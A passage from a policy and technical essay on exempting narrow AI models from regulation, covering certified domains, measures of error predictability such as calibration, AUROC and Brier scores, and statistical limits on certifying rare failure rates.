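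Under this definition, an applicant needs to find only one permitted predictor that scores well, because the best one must score at least as well. A poor score proves less, since the applicant may have missed a better predictor, but the regulator can reasonably leave the search to the applicant, who wants the exemption.

The clause should also specify when the forecast is made. Some predictors work before the model runs, while others, such as content filters, check the finished output before anyone receives it. Checking the output is usually easier, but it doesn't help if the model has already sent the email or moved the money. The predictor can be a person, a separate program or the model itself. The paper warns against relying on the model's own forecasts, partly because training it to estimate its errors may conflict with training it to do the task well.

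### From validity envelope to certified domain

A model that is unreliable overall can still be useful to people who know where it works. The paper calls the conditions under which someone can expect valid results the model's "validity envelope". Formally, it is the largest part of the mix of cases in which average validity is at least some level ω and the predictor's average loss is at most some level σ. A self-driving car's envelope might include straight roads in clear weather but exclude mountain roads in fog.

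The paper describes a test of this idea on GPT-3 models that reformatted messy data. A small separate predictor estimated each answer's chance of being right, and the researchers rejected cases where the estimate was below 1%. This avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers. The share of correct answers among the remaining cases rose from 55.2% to 69.2%, which is still far too low for an exemption.

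Both limits in the definition are averages, and a developer could exploit that. Suppose a model succeeds in 9,900 of 10,000 cases and the rule requires 95% validity. The developer could add 400 cases from a group for which the model always fails, and average validity would still be 95.2%. The Brier score would improve from 0.0099 to 0.0095, because the predictor could forecast those 400 failures perfectly. A drafter can prevent this by requiring minimum validity for each identifiable group as well as overall.

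A certified domain is a boundary written into a rule, and it should lie inside the envelope, which is a finding about the model. Someone must be able to check, at the time of use, whether a case falls within the domain. The paper's variables already cover inputs and users, but a legal definition also needs to specify the permitted outputs, the tools connected to the model and the operating conditions. Connected tools matter because an output such as "Issue a refund" is only text unless the model is connected to a payment system.

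### Three candidates for exemption

Three invented candidates show how much the work of writing a domain can vary.

The collision network, a simplified version of the ACAS Xu networks, advises a drone how to turn when another aircraft approaches. According to *Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization* (2021), each ACAS Xu network takes five numbers as inputs and has six hidden layers of 50 units, which works out at about 13,000 parameters. The experimental system switches between 45 of these networks. Although the collision network is tiny, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) notes that wrong advice could send an aircraft towards the one it is trying to avoid.

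The sepsis alarm estimates a hospital patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It resembles the Sepsis ImmunoScore, which the FDA (2024) allowed onto the market with an unusually precise description of its use. The ImmunoScore takes up to 22 specified inputs from a patient's health record and assigns one of four risk categories. It is for patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis and have ordered a blood culture, and doctors must not rely on it alone. The manufacturer must also report results for subgroups and list situations in which the device may perform worse than expected. The FDA still decided that this type of device needed premarket notification, so a narrow, well-defined domain was not enough for an exemption.

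The chatbot has one billion parameters and answers customers' questions for an online shop. Under the EU's recitals, models begin to count as general-purpose at about that size.

| | Collision network | Sepsis alarm | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome to forecast | Whether the aircraft stay a safe distance apart | Whether the risk category fits what happens to the patient within 24 hours | Whether the answer is correct under the shop's policies and safe to follow |
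| Inputs | Distance, bearing, relative heading and both speeds, each within a set range | 20 named measurements, with a limit on how many may be missing | Typed questions in English about orders, deliveries and returns |
| Users | Trained drone pilots | Doctors and nurses treating adults with suspected sepsis | Adult customers who have signed in |
| Outputs | Five possible pieces of advice | Four risk categories | Text of up to 200 words |
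| Connected tools | A cockpit-style display, with no control of the drone | The health record, read-only | The order database, read-only |
| Conditions | One other aircraft, at the same altitude, with working sensors | Hospitals whose laboratories use the tested equipment | A fixed version of the model, with staff available to take over |

A few lines of ordinary code can check whether the collision network's inputs are within range. Much of the sepsis alarm's domain is also easy to check from the patient's record, although "suspected sepsis" depends on a doctor's judgement. The chatbot's domain is far harder to enforce. A customer might write that a bottle of cleaning fluid leaked in the post and a child swallowed some, which is both a delivery question and a medical emergency. If the shop uses a second model to decide which questions are in the domain, that model's mistakes become part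 of the risk.

Restricting the outputs would help more. If the chatbot could only choose from 200 replies, staff could check and approve every sentence a customer might read. The chatbot couldn't invent a dangerous reply, though it could still do damage by choosing the wrong one.

A domain can be written down without being fully tested. In its guidance, EASA asks applicants to prove that they have covered the whole operational design domain. Stefani et al. (2026) argue that there is an engineering gap here, because the domain is often just a list of conditions, which does not show how to cover their combinations. Dividing each of the collision network's five inputs into ten ranges already gives 100,000 combinations. For the chatbot, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 possible 20-token messages, although most are nonsense.

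### Predictable but harmful

The main objection to this approach is that a model can be predictable without being safe. Under the formal definition, a model that always fails has an unpredictability of zero, because always predicting failure is always correct. *Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues, 2022) also applies predictability to both correct and incorrect outcomes.

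*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* recommends looking for systems that combine high validity with low unpredictability, and accepting some trade-off between them. In the virtual arena, one of the more accurate agents was much harder to predict than a weaker one, and the paper suggests that the weaker one might be the better choice. This advice addresses models that fail at their task, but not models that succeed at a harmful task.

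*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2022) reports a case of this kind. Organisers of an arms control conference had asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, to talk about how others might misuse its technology. The company's software normally penalised molecules it predicted would be toxic. As an experiment, staff changed it to reward them instead. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the software proposed 40,000 substances in under six hours on a 2015 Mac, including known chemical weapons. The team made none of them (King's College London, *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons*, 2022).

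*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, points out that the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect the software, but that the toxicity of the new molecules remained a prediction. The experiment therefore did not prove that the molecules would work as weapons. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar quoted by Scientific American, cautioned that what looks possible in theory has often failed in real weapons programmes.

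The ease of redirecting the software is reason enough to worry about an exemption. The software was a narrow tool and did what its users asked. "It wasn't any different from something we had done before," Fabio Urbina, one of the scientists, told Scientific American. In both uses, it could have scored well on a test of whether its molecules matched its instructions. The modest hardware suggests that a compute threshold would have missed it too.

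A certified domain that allowed only searches for medicines would have formally excluded the experiment, but a domain restrains a malicious user only if something enforces it. The company's chief executive, Sean Ekins, suggested giving outsiders access through an online interface that could steer results away from toxicity and limit the number of molecules per user. A developer that has published the model's parameters can't enforce such limits, so a regulator has to consider what anyone could do with the model.

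### How much work a severity limit does

The obvious fix is to also limit how severe the worst plausible outcome may be. The Red Cross's two proposed bans on autonomous weapons, taken together, have the same structure. Its newer paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), adds that commanders must judge whether every strike a weapon could make while active is lawful, which they can do only under tight limits on the weapon and its surroundings. The bans are still proposals, and *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a UN weapons conference in November failed to launch treaty negotiations.

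In aviation, worse failures have to be rarer. The US Federal Aviation Administration sets out this relationship in *AC 25.1309-1B*, its guidance on the safety of aircraft systems. The International Federation of Airworthiness gives figures from the EU's rules for a class of vertical take-off aircraft, where the permitted probability is 10^-9 for catastrophic failures and 10^-3 for minor ones, a millionfold difference based on severity alone.

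With a limit like this, many cases can be decided on severity alone. If the worst a chatbot can do is send someone a wrong delivery date, an exemption would be reasonable even if its errors were random. Such an exemption would rest on low stakes, like the EU's existing one for narrow tasks. But if a failure could kill hundreds of people, a good forecast score is not nearly enough. For a system that causes a disaster once in a million uses, a predictor that always predicts "no disaster" has a near-perfect Brier score of about 0.000001. The collision network would need much stronger evidence, such as a mathematical proof.

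Rare harms can also outweigh common ones in cases that look harmless. Suppose 2% of the chatbot's answers are wrong and each mistake costs a customer £10, an average of 20p per conversation. If one conversation in a million also leads to harm valued at £1 million, that adds £1 per conversation, five times as much. A validity test on a few thousand conversations would measure the first cost well but probably miss the second. The severity limit therefore has to cover rare cases such as the child who swallowed cleaning fluid, as well as common ones such as the late parcel.

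Predictability matters most when mistakes are serious but people can do something about them. Two sepsis alarms might each miss 5% of cases, one at random and the other almost only among patients taking drugs that suppress the immune system. The average error and the possible harm are the same, so a severity limit would treat the two alarms alike. But doctors can order extra tests for patients on those drugs, whereas they can't tell which patients the first alarm will miss. That is a good reason to prefer the second alarm, as long as ward staff know about the pattern and have time to run the tests.

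## Measuring whether a model's errors can be forecast

A sepsis alarm might miss patients at random, or it might miss a recognisable group. To tell which, an evaluator needs a record of what happened to each patient and a forecast for each one, usually a confidence score that gives the chance of the output being right. Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score all compare these forecasts with outcomes. An evaluator can measure consistency without forecasts by running the same task repeatedly. The formulas below are adapted from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026).

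Two invented models show how the measurements differ. Each handles 1,000 cases and gets 900 right. Model A states 90% confidence in every answer. Model B states 99% confidence in 800 answers, of which 792 are right, and 54% confidence in the other 200, of which 108 are right.

### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and how often the model is right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts the cases into bins by confidence, such as 80–90% and 90–100%, and finds the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers. ECE is the average gap, with larger bins counting for more:

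ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |y_b − c_b|

Here n_b is the number of cases in bin b, N is the total number of cases, y_b is the share of right answers in the bin and c_b is the average confidence. A score of 0 is perfect.

All 1,000 of Model A's answers fall into one bin, with a confidence of 0.90. It gets 900 of them right, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0. Model B's answers fall into two bins. It gets 792 out of 800 right in the bin with a confidence of 0.99, and 108 out of 200 right in the bin with a confidence of 0.54, so its ECE is also 0.

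Calibration alone isn't a sufficient test, because anyone who knows a model's average accuracy can make perfectly calibrated forecasts by repeating that number for every case. A rule that required only a low expected calibration error (ECE) would exempt a model that fails at random, as long as its developer knew how often it failed.

A rule also has to specify the bins, because they affect the ECE. Suppose a model gives 500 answers with 81% confidence and gets 89% of them right, then gives another 500 with 89% confidence and gets 81% right. The model is less accurate when it is more confident. But in a single bin from 80% to 90%, its average confidence and accuracy are both 85%, so the ECE is 0. With bins half as wide, the ECE is 0.08.

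### Discrimination

Discrimination is the ability of confidence scores to separate the cases a model will get right from those it will get wrong. AUROC measures it by pairing every right answer with every wrong one and counting how often the right answer has the higher confidence. A tie counts as half:

AUROC = (correctly ordered pairs + ½ × tied pairs) / (right answers × wrong answers)

For Model A, every pair is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. Model B has 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, which makes 90,000 pairs. In 792 × 92 = 72,864 of them, the right answer has a confidence of 99% and the wrong one 54%. Another 16,272 pairs are ties, which each count as half, adding 8,136. The AUROC is therefore (72,864 + 8,136) / 90,000 = 0.90.

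The rule also has to specify how ties are scored. The formula Rabanser and colleagues printed gives no credit for ties, which would lower Model B's score to 0.81 and Model A's to 0.

If staff have time to check 200 answers, they can check the 200 that Model B marked at 54% and find 92 of its 100 mistakes. With Model A, they would have to pick 200 at random and would find about 20 mistakes.

AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which calibration does not, but it can be high even when calibration is poor because it depends only on the order of the scores. If all of Model B's confidences were halved, to 49.5% and 27%, its AUROC would still be 0.90. But a user who accepted only answers above 50% would reject everything, including 800 answers, almost all of them correct.

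### The Brier score

The Brier score, the squared penalty from the formal definition of predictability, responds to both kinds of fault. With c as the confidence and y as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the formula is:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (c − y)²

Model A scores 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. For Model B, the 800 confident answers average 0.0099 and the other 200 average 0.2484, which gives 0.0576 overall.

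| | ECE (0 is best) | AUROC (1 is best) | Brier (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Model B | 0 | 0.90 | 0.0576 |
| Model B with every confidence halved | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.268 |

A limit on the Brier score partly tests how accurate the model is. A forecaster who always gives the model's overall accuracy, p, as the chance that an answer will be right scores p(1 − p), where lower is better. That is 0.25 for a model that is right half the time but 0.09 for one that is wrong 90% of the time, so the less accurate model gets the better score even though neither forecast distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

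The skill score, 1 − Brier / [p(1 − p)], corrects for this by measuring the improvement over that simple forecast. Model A scores 0 and Model B scores 0.36. A drafter who limits the Brier score should probably also set a minimum skill score.

### Consistency over repeated runs

A model is consistent if it does the same thing each time it attempts the same task. To measure this, Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times, find the share p of runs that succeed, and average (2p − 1)² over all tasks. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all five succeed, 0.36 if four do and 0.04 if three do.

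Two agents that each succeed 60% of the time can be at opposite ends of this scale. An agent that always succeeds on six out of ten tasks and always fails on the other four scores 1, while an agent that succeeds in three out of five runs on every task scores 0.04. The first agent's owner can quickly find the four tasks it fails and stop using it for them. The second agent might grant one customer a refund and deny it to another with an identical claim.

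A task that the agent fails in all five runs also scores 1, so a high score can mean that the agent fails consistently. The score also depends on the number of runs, so a fair comparison needs the same number for each model. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would score close to 0 over many runs, but would average 0.2 over five.

Consistency can also cover how an agent reaches its result and how much each run costs. An agent that uses 1,000 tokens on one run and 50,000 on the next is hard to budget for, even if both answers are right.

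### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns confidence scores into a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a guaranteed rate. For example, the shop chatbot is restricted to 200 approved replies. Its developer collects 999 past questions whose right replies are known, and scores each right reply by how unlikely the model rated it. To get a 90% guarantee, the developer sets the cut-off at the 900th smallest score. For each new question, the system lists every approved reply that scores at or below the cut-off. This list has at least a 90% chance of containing the right reply. In general, with n past cases and an allowed error rate α, the cut-off is the kth smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.

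The guarantee holds for any model, however poor its confidence scores. It assumes only that the past and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. This is true if all the questions are drawn independently from the same source, but not once the shop launches a new product and customers start asking about it.

The guarantee is also an average over all questions. If one question in a hundred is a medical emergency, a system could list the right reply for 91% of ordinary questions and for no emergencies, and still meet the 90% target. The guarantee does not ensure that the lists are short enough to use, since a list of all 200 replies always contains the right one. If the shop let the chatbot answer alone only when its list had a single reply, the 90% guarantee would not apply to those answers as a group, so the developer would have to measure their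 error rate separately.

### Forecasting success from the demands of a question

Experiments can test whether larger or smaller models are easier to forecast. The broadest test so far is ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), which forecasts whether a language model will answer a question correctly before anyone runs the model. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues describe it in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Nature, April 2026).

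The method starts with 18 scales that rate what a question demands, from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual the question is and how much material it contains, which can make it harder without requiring more ability. Each step up a scale is meant to correspond to a roughly tenfold drop in the share of people who could answer. For example, a well-known puzzle from child psychology is about where a girl will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away. It might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A nineteenth number measures how hard the answer is to guess, which separates multiple-choice questions from open ones.

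OpenAI's GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, drawn from 20 published benchmarks. To check the ratings, five of the researchers rated a sample of 900 questions. GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where anything above 0.7 counts as good. The team then ran 15 models on all the questions and, for each model, trained a random forest, a simple statistical method that averages many decision trees, to estimate the probability of success from the 19 numbers.

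On questions held back from training, the forecasts had an average AUROC of 0.84 and an average ECE of 0.01, with more accurate models given more weight. The team also fine-tuned a Llama model with eight billion parameters to make the same forecasts from the text of the questions. It matched the AUROC but had an ECE of 0.04, and it took about 300 GPU hours for each model, compared with four seconds on a laptop-class processor for the random forest. Once someone has paid for the ratings, a regulator could easily repeat the random forest method.

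The preprint of the same work, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), gives figures for each model. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained the Qwen models in the table on the outputs of its much larger model, R1. These models and OpenAI's o1 are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before answering.

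| Model | Right answers | AUROC, benchmarks used in training | AUROC, unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 21.6% | 0.785 | 0.716 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 37.8% | 0.813 | 0.778 |
| Llama, 11 billion | 46.3% | 0.820 | 0.786 |
| Llama, 90 billion | 64.5% | 0.860 | 0.804 |
| Llama, 405 billion | 68.3% | 0.870 | 0.818 |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 35.3% | 0.781 | 0.705 |
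| Distilled Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5% | 0.813 | 0.676 |
| Distilled Qwen, 14 billion | 69.8% | 0.828 | 0.691 |
| Distilled Qwen, 32 billion | 74.8% | 0.841 | 0.703 |
| GPT-4o | 71.3% | 0.882 | 0.826 |
| o1 | 84.3% | 0.853 | 0.710 |

On familiar benchmarks, the larger models in both families were easier to forecast. The expected calibration error (ECE) was at most 0.015 for all 15 models, so a test of calibration alone would not have shown the difference.

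Some of the gap between large and small models may come from the choice of questions. AUROC tends to be high when a test includes some questions a model will almost certainly get right and others it will almost certainly get wrong. Zhou and colleagues point out that the collection has very few extremely easy questions for the weaker models. The team had tried to avoid easy benchmarks, and adding easier questions might narrow the gap. The strongest models have the reverse problem, too few questions that are hard enough. The two weakest models also had no training in following instructions and often repeated the question instead of answering it.

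When the team held back whole tasks from the predictor's training, the average AUROC fell to 0.81. When it held back whole benchmarks, whose questions combine demands differently, the average fell to 0.75, so the predictor put about one pair in four in the wrong order. The other methods did worse, with the fine-tuned Llama falling to 0.69 and a predictor based on the words in each question falling to 0.48, slightly below chance.

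Size also mattered less on unseen benchmarks. The trend held among the Llama models but not among the distilled Qwen models. The Qwen model with 32 billion parameters was slightly harder to forecast than the Llama model with one billion, even though it answered more than three times as many questions correctly. Predictability fell from 0.853 to 0.710 for o1, the most accurate of the 15 models.

These figures are probably too favourable to all the models, because Zhou and colleagues used only questions with a clear right answer and dropped about 12% of them when two AI graders couldn't agree on a confident verdict. Real customers also ask questions without a clear right answer. The forecasts predict only whether an answer will be correct, so they don't distinguish a harmless mistake from a dangerous one.

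### Agents that rate their own work

In a 2026 paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models as agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and were released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tests used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks, such as finding facts on the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds.

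Each agent attempted every task five times. Where possible, the team set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word, to zero. The remaining variation came from sources such as rounding and the load on the company's servers. After each attempt, the agent had to rate its confidence in the result from 0 to 100. Ordinary customers can't inspect a model's internal workings, so asking for a number is often the only practical way to get a confidence score.

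Calibration, meaning how closely a model's confidence scores match its overall success rate, improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models, and generally improved with size. Discrimination, meaning how well the scores separate the tasks a model will fail from those it will complete, improved less consistently. It rose on τ-bench in newer models, but on GAIA it showed no clear improvement and got worse in some of the most recent ones.

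Even on τ-bench, the confidence scores were of little practical use. For most models, accepting only the most confident answers was no better than accepting the same number at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did better than random, and the improvement was modest. A company that wanted its agent to pass difficult refund requests to staff could not have relied on most of these agents to identify those requests.

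Unlike calibration, consistency was often as high in smaller models as in larger ones, or higher. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways to solve a task, so its runs vary more. Repeated failure may also contribute, since a weak agent that fails a task five times out of five gets a perfect consistency score. They offer a similar explanation for why some models were more consistent on GAIA's hardest tasks.

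The comparison by size is rough because companies do not publish parameter counts for most of these models. It in effect compares cheaper product lines with more expensive ones, and several of the small models are also among the oldest. The τ-bench results cover only 26 of the 50 airline tasks, because an earlier audit found errors in the other 24. Removing those 24 made the agents look much better calibrated, since an agent that solves a task confidently looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. A regulator would therefore have to audit its answer key before testing models for predictability.

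### Systematic and erratic errors

A model can fail systematically, with the same wrong answer each time, or erratically, with a different answer on each attempt. Statisticians separate the two by splitting the average squared error into bias and variance:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 has a bias of 2 and no variance, so its mean squared error is 4. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half has no bias and a variance of 4, so its mean squared error is also 4. A user can correct the first model by subtracting 2 but can't correct the second in advance.

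Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used this split in *The Hot Mess of AI* to study how language models fail. They call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which would be 0 for the first model above and 1 for the second. They normally took at least 30 samples per question from each of several reasoning models, including Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, fixing real software bugs, and answering questions about AI safety. For multiple choice, they replaced squared distance with a measure suited to probabilities, and two other versions of the split gave similar results.

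On all these tasks, the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its errors that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, so difficulty could have explained the pattern. To check, the team split the attempts at each science question and software bug into a longer half and a shorter half. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were considerably more erratic. Reasoning length could therefore be a useful warning sign for an outside predictor, although the study doesn't establish why longer reasoning and more erratic errors occur together.

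The effect of size depended on difficulty. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy general knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, their errors tended to be less consistent, though Hägele and colleagues describe this trend as noisy. In a separate experiment, they trained small networks to imitate an optimisation algorithm, and bias also fell faster than variance as the networks grew.

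Erratic errors can make up a larger share of a model's errors even when there are fewer of them. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 3 and a variance of 1, and a larger one has 0.4 and 0.6. The larger model's variance is 40% lower, but it makes up 60% of the error, compared with 25% for the small model. In the Qwen3 experiment, larger models were more accurate at every level of difficulty, and accuracy improved fastest on the hardest questions.

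Averaging several answers reduces erratic errors. With o4-mini on science questions, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, up to 32, while bias stayed the same. A developer could use more computing to steady a document classifier this way. Averaging helps an agent much less, because an action such as issuing a refund can't be averaged with later attempts once it has been taken.

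### Size as a stand-in for predictability

The idea that scale can make models worse in this respect predates ADeLe. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* appeared in Nature in 2024, and four of its six authors later worked on ADeLe, where the larger models were mostly easier to forecast. However, reliability and ease of forecasting are separate properties, and the newer studies also differ from each other in what they measure.

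| Study | What it measures | Effect of greater size |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | How well an outside predictor ranks questions before the model runs | Better on familiar benchmarks, mixed on unseen ones |
| Rabanser and colleagues, calibration | Whether the agent's own confidence matches its success rate | Generally better |
| Rabanser and colleagues, consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task have the same result | Often worse |
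| Hägele and colleagues | The share of error that varies between attempts | More consistent errors on easy questions, less consistent on the hardest |

Most of the apparent disagreement comes from these differences. A large model can be easier to forecast than a small one even if it is less consistent. For example, a large model might always get 90% of questions right and get the other 10% right half the time. Its consistency score over many runs would be about 0.9, but if the difficult questions are easy to recognise, a predictor can reach an AUROC of about 0.97. A small model might always get the same 60% right and the same 40% wrong, with no visible pattern to its failures. It would be perfectly consistent, but a predictor would have an AUROC of 0.5 on new questions.

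Size is therefore a poor proxy for predictability, which can depend more on the kind of model and the kind of question. Among the Llama models, a 405-fold increase in parameters raised the AUROC by 0.085, while moving to unseen benchmarks lowered o1's by 0.143.

A drafter also has to choose a measurement that suits the use. Forecasting single cases requires good discrimination, while calibration is enough for forecasting totals. An airline that has to treat identical refund claims alike needs consistency.

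All three studies tested language models, mostly on broad collections of tasks, so they provide little evidence about the collision network or the sepsis alarm. They are more relevant to the shop's chatbot, which has the same number of parameters as the smallest Llama. For that Llama, the predictor put about one pair in five in the wrong order even on familiar benchmarks, which is a reason not to assume that a small chatbot is predictable. But those benchmarks test subjects such as chemistry, law and mathematics, so the developer would have to use the shop's own questions to measure how well anyone can forecast mistakes about deliveries and returns.

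## Bounding the failure rate by sampling

A model can be easy to forecast and still fail too often, so a regulator also needs an upper limit on its failure rate, backed by tests. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, point out that AI laws require acceptable risk without specifying a numerical limit or a way to check that a model meets it. They propose a pass-or-fail certificate for models, drawing on aircraft certification.

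### A limit first, then a test

In the first stage, before anyone tests the model, a public authority sets the acceptable failure probability. It also sets the range of input variation, such as glare on a camera or different wordings of a question, within which the model must keep giving stable answers. Engineers can't derive the acceptable failure probability. Levy and Perl compare it to a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society will tolerate.

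In the second stage, the developer runs two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA:

1. Take an input that the model classifies correctly, such as a photo of a pedestrian, and generate random variations of it within the permitted range.
2. For each variation, record the runner-up score, which is the highest confidence the model gives to any wrong answer.
3. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they don't, rescale them with a standard formula (the Box-Cox transformation) and check again. If they still don't, stop without a result.
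4. From the fitted curve, calculate how often the runner-up score would cross a set threshold. Each crossing counts as a failure.
5. Repeat this for many inputs in the same category, average the results and add a margin for sampling error.

The model passes if the average failure rate plus the margin is no higher than the limit. The tools need only the model's inputs and confidence scores, so an outside body could repeat the test without seeing the parameters. A material update to the model requires a new certificate.

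In one example from *RoMA*, Levy and Katz (2021) made 10,000 variations of an image. The runner-up scores averaged 0.499, with a standard deviation of 0.059. The threshold of 0.6 is about 1.7 standard deviations above that average, so about 4% of a normal curve lies beyond it. Counting failures would have worked just as well here, since about 400 of the variations should have crossed the threshold. The curve is useful when failures are too rare to appear in the sample.

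This procedure doesn't count every wrong answer as a failure. It excludes a wrong answer given with 55% confidence, because Levy and Katz expect a safety-critical system to warn its operator when confidence is that low. It also excludes inputs that the model gets wrong from the start. In *gRoMA*, Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023) tested a network that sorts small photos into ten categories. The network misclassified about 6% of its test photos, yet every category scored above 99.5% for robustness. A rule that calculated the failure rate from such scores alone would miss most of the failures.

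### The check against exact counts

Levy and Perl's main evidence for RoMA is a comparison with Exact Count, an algorithm that divides the input space into ever smaller pieces until each is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. They report that the two methods' results differed by less than 1% on small aircraft collision networks, and that RoMA took under 16 minutes while Exact Count took hours.

The experiment in *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) supports less than that, because both methods produced results on only six networks, all small and synthetic. Their results differed by at most one percentage point. RoMA took about eight minutes for each network, and Exact Count took between four minutes and an hour. On all five of the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, Exact Count timed out after 24 hours. RoMA finished those in 10 to 15 minutes, but there were no exact figures to check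 its answers against.

The six synthetic networks also failed on between about 11% and 95% of inputs. An error of one percentage point hardly matters at those rates, but it is ten times a limit of 1 in 1,000 and ten million times a limit of 1 in a billion. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about the rare failures a regulator would need the method to measure. RoMA also overstated the robustness of four of the six networks.

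The assumption that scores are normally distributed is also shaky. In Levy and Katz's image tests, fewer than 13% of images met it before rescaling. After rescaling, the method returned a result for 82% of images in one experiment and 90% in another. The network may behave most strangely on the images without a result, so a rule should specify how to count them.

The method is harder to apply to text. Levy and colleagues tested two versions of a language model that labels sentences as positive or negative. When they swapped words for similar ones, the scores were normally distributed for 82% of sentences with one version and 75% with the other. With typing errors, the scores failed the normality check even after rescaling. RoMA's estimates still came within 0.2 points of a full count, though again at failure rates of 5% to 6%. Levy and Perl accept that the formal guarantee no longer holds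 in such cases. They suggest narrowing the range of variation until the scores become normal, or testing every variation.

They also acknowledge that the certificate covers random faults but not deliberate attacks, that it does not extend to unfamiliar inputs, and that random sampling can miss a narrow region where the model fails badly. Their example, a car's emergency braking camera, is worked out on paper and has no measured results. It sets a failure limit of 10^-9 per hour and divides it between glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise, weighting each by how often it occurs. RoMA, however, estimates failures per image. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second takes 108,000 an hour, so if any single misread picture could cause a failure, the limit per picture would be about 10^-14.

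### How many tests a limit needs

The simplest certificate assumes nothing about confidence scores. The developer runs n independent tests on cases drawn from the certified domain, and the model passes if none fails. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)^n. For 99% confidence, that chance must be at most 1%:

n ≥ ln(0.01) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 4.6 / p

Levy and Perl use a different formula, Hoeffding's inequality, for the margin in the last step. With a margin of t, it requires:

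n ≥ ln(1 / 0.01) / (2t²) ≈ 2.3 / t²

The measured failure rate plus the margin must stay within the limit, so the margin cannot exceed the limit even if nothing fails.

| Limit | Tests needed with no failures | Tests needed with Hoeffding's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,603 | 2.3 million |
| 1 in a million | 4.6 million | 2.3 × 10^12 |
| 1 in a billion | 4.6 billion | 2.3 × 10^18 |

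Hoeffding's inequality requires so many tests because it holds for any average of values between fixed bounds and doesn't make use of the fact that failures are rare. At a million tests a second, running the number of tests in the table's last entry would take about 73,000 years. The gRoMA trial used 100 images per category and a margin of five percentage points, so even its best category, which scored 99.91%, would only support an upper limit of about 5% on the failure rate. Levy and colleagues had to assume that scores were close to normally distributed to support even that limit. Without that assumption, Hoeffding's inequality allows up to a 61% chance that the true score is more than five points lower.

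The 99% means a model that fails too often has at most a 1 in 100 chance of passing by luck. It does not limit the share of such models among those that pass.

Requiring zero failures can also reject good models. A model that fails once in 10,000 cases has a tenth of the failure rate allowed by a limit of 1 in 1,000, but it has only a 63% chance of passing all 4,603 tests. Allowing one failure in 6,638 tests gives the same 99% confidence and raises that chance to 86%. The rule has to fix the number of tests beforehand, or a developer could keep testing until the result looked good.

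All these figures assume that the tests are independent and resemble real use. A developer can make the tests unrepresentative by choosing a favourable mix of them. The figures also assume that the grader recognises every failure. If the grader misses half of all failures, a clean run of 4,603 tests supports an upper limit on the failure rate of only about 1 in 500.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied this kind of arithmetic to eight existing safety test suites and found them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. AdvBench, a widely used set, has 520 harmful prompts. A model that refused them all would have shown only that its failure rate on similar prompts is below about 1 in 113.

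### Aviation's limit and how aviation treats software

The International Federation of Airworthiness gets the figure of 10^-9 per hour from a target of less than one accident in 10 million hours. It assumes that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, and allots each a hundredth of the target rate, or one failure in a billion hours. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has roughly a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, according to Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*.

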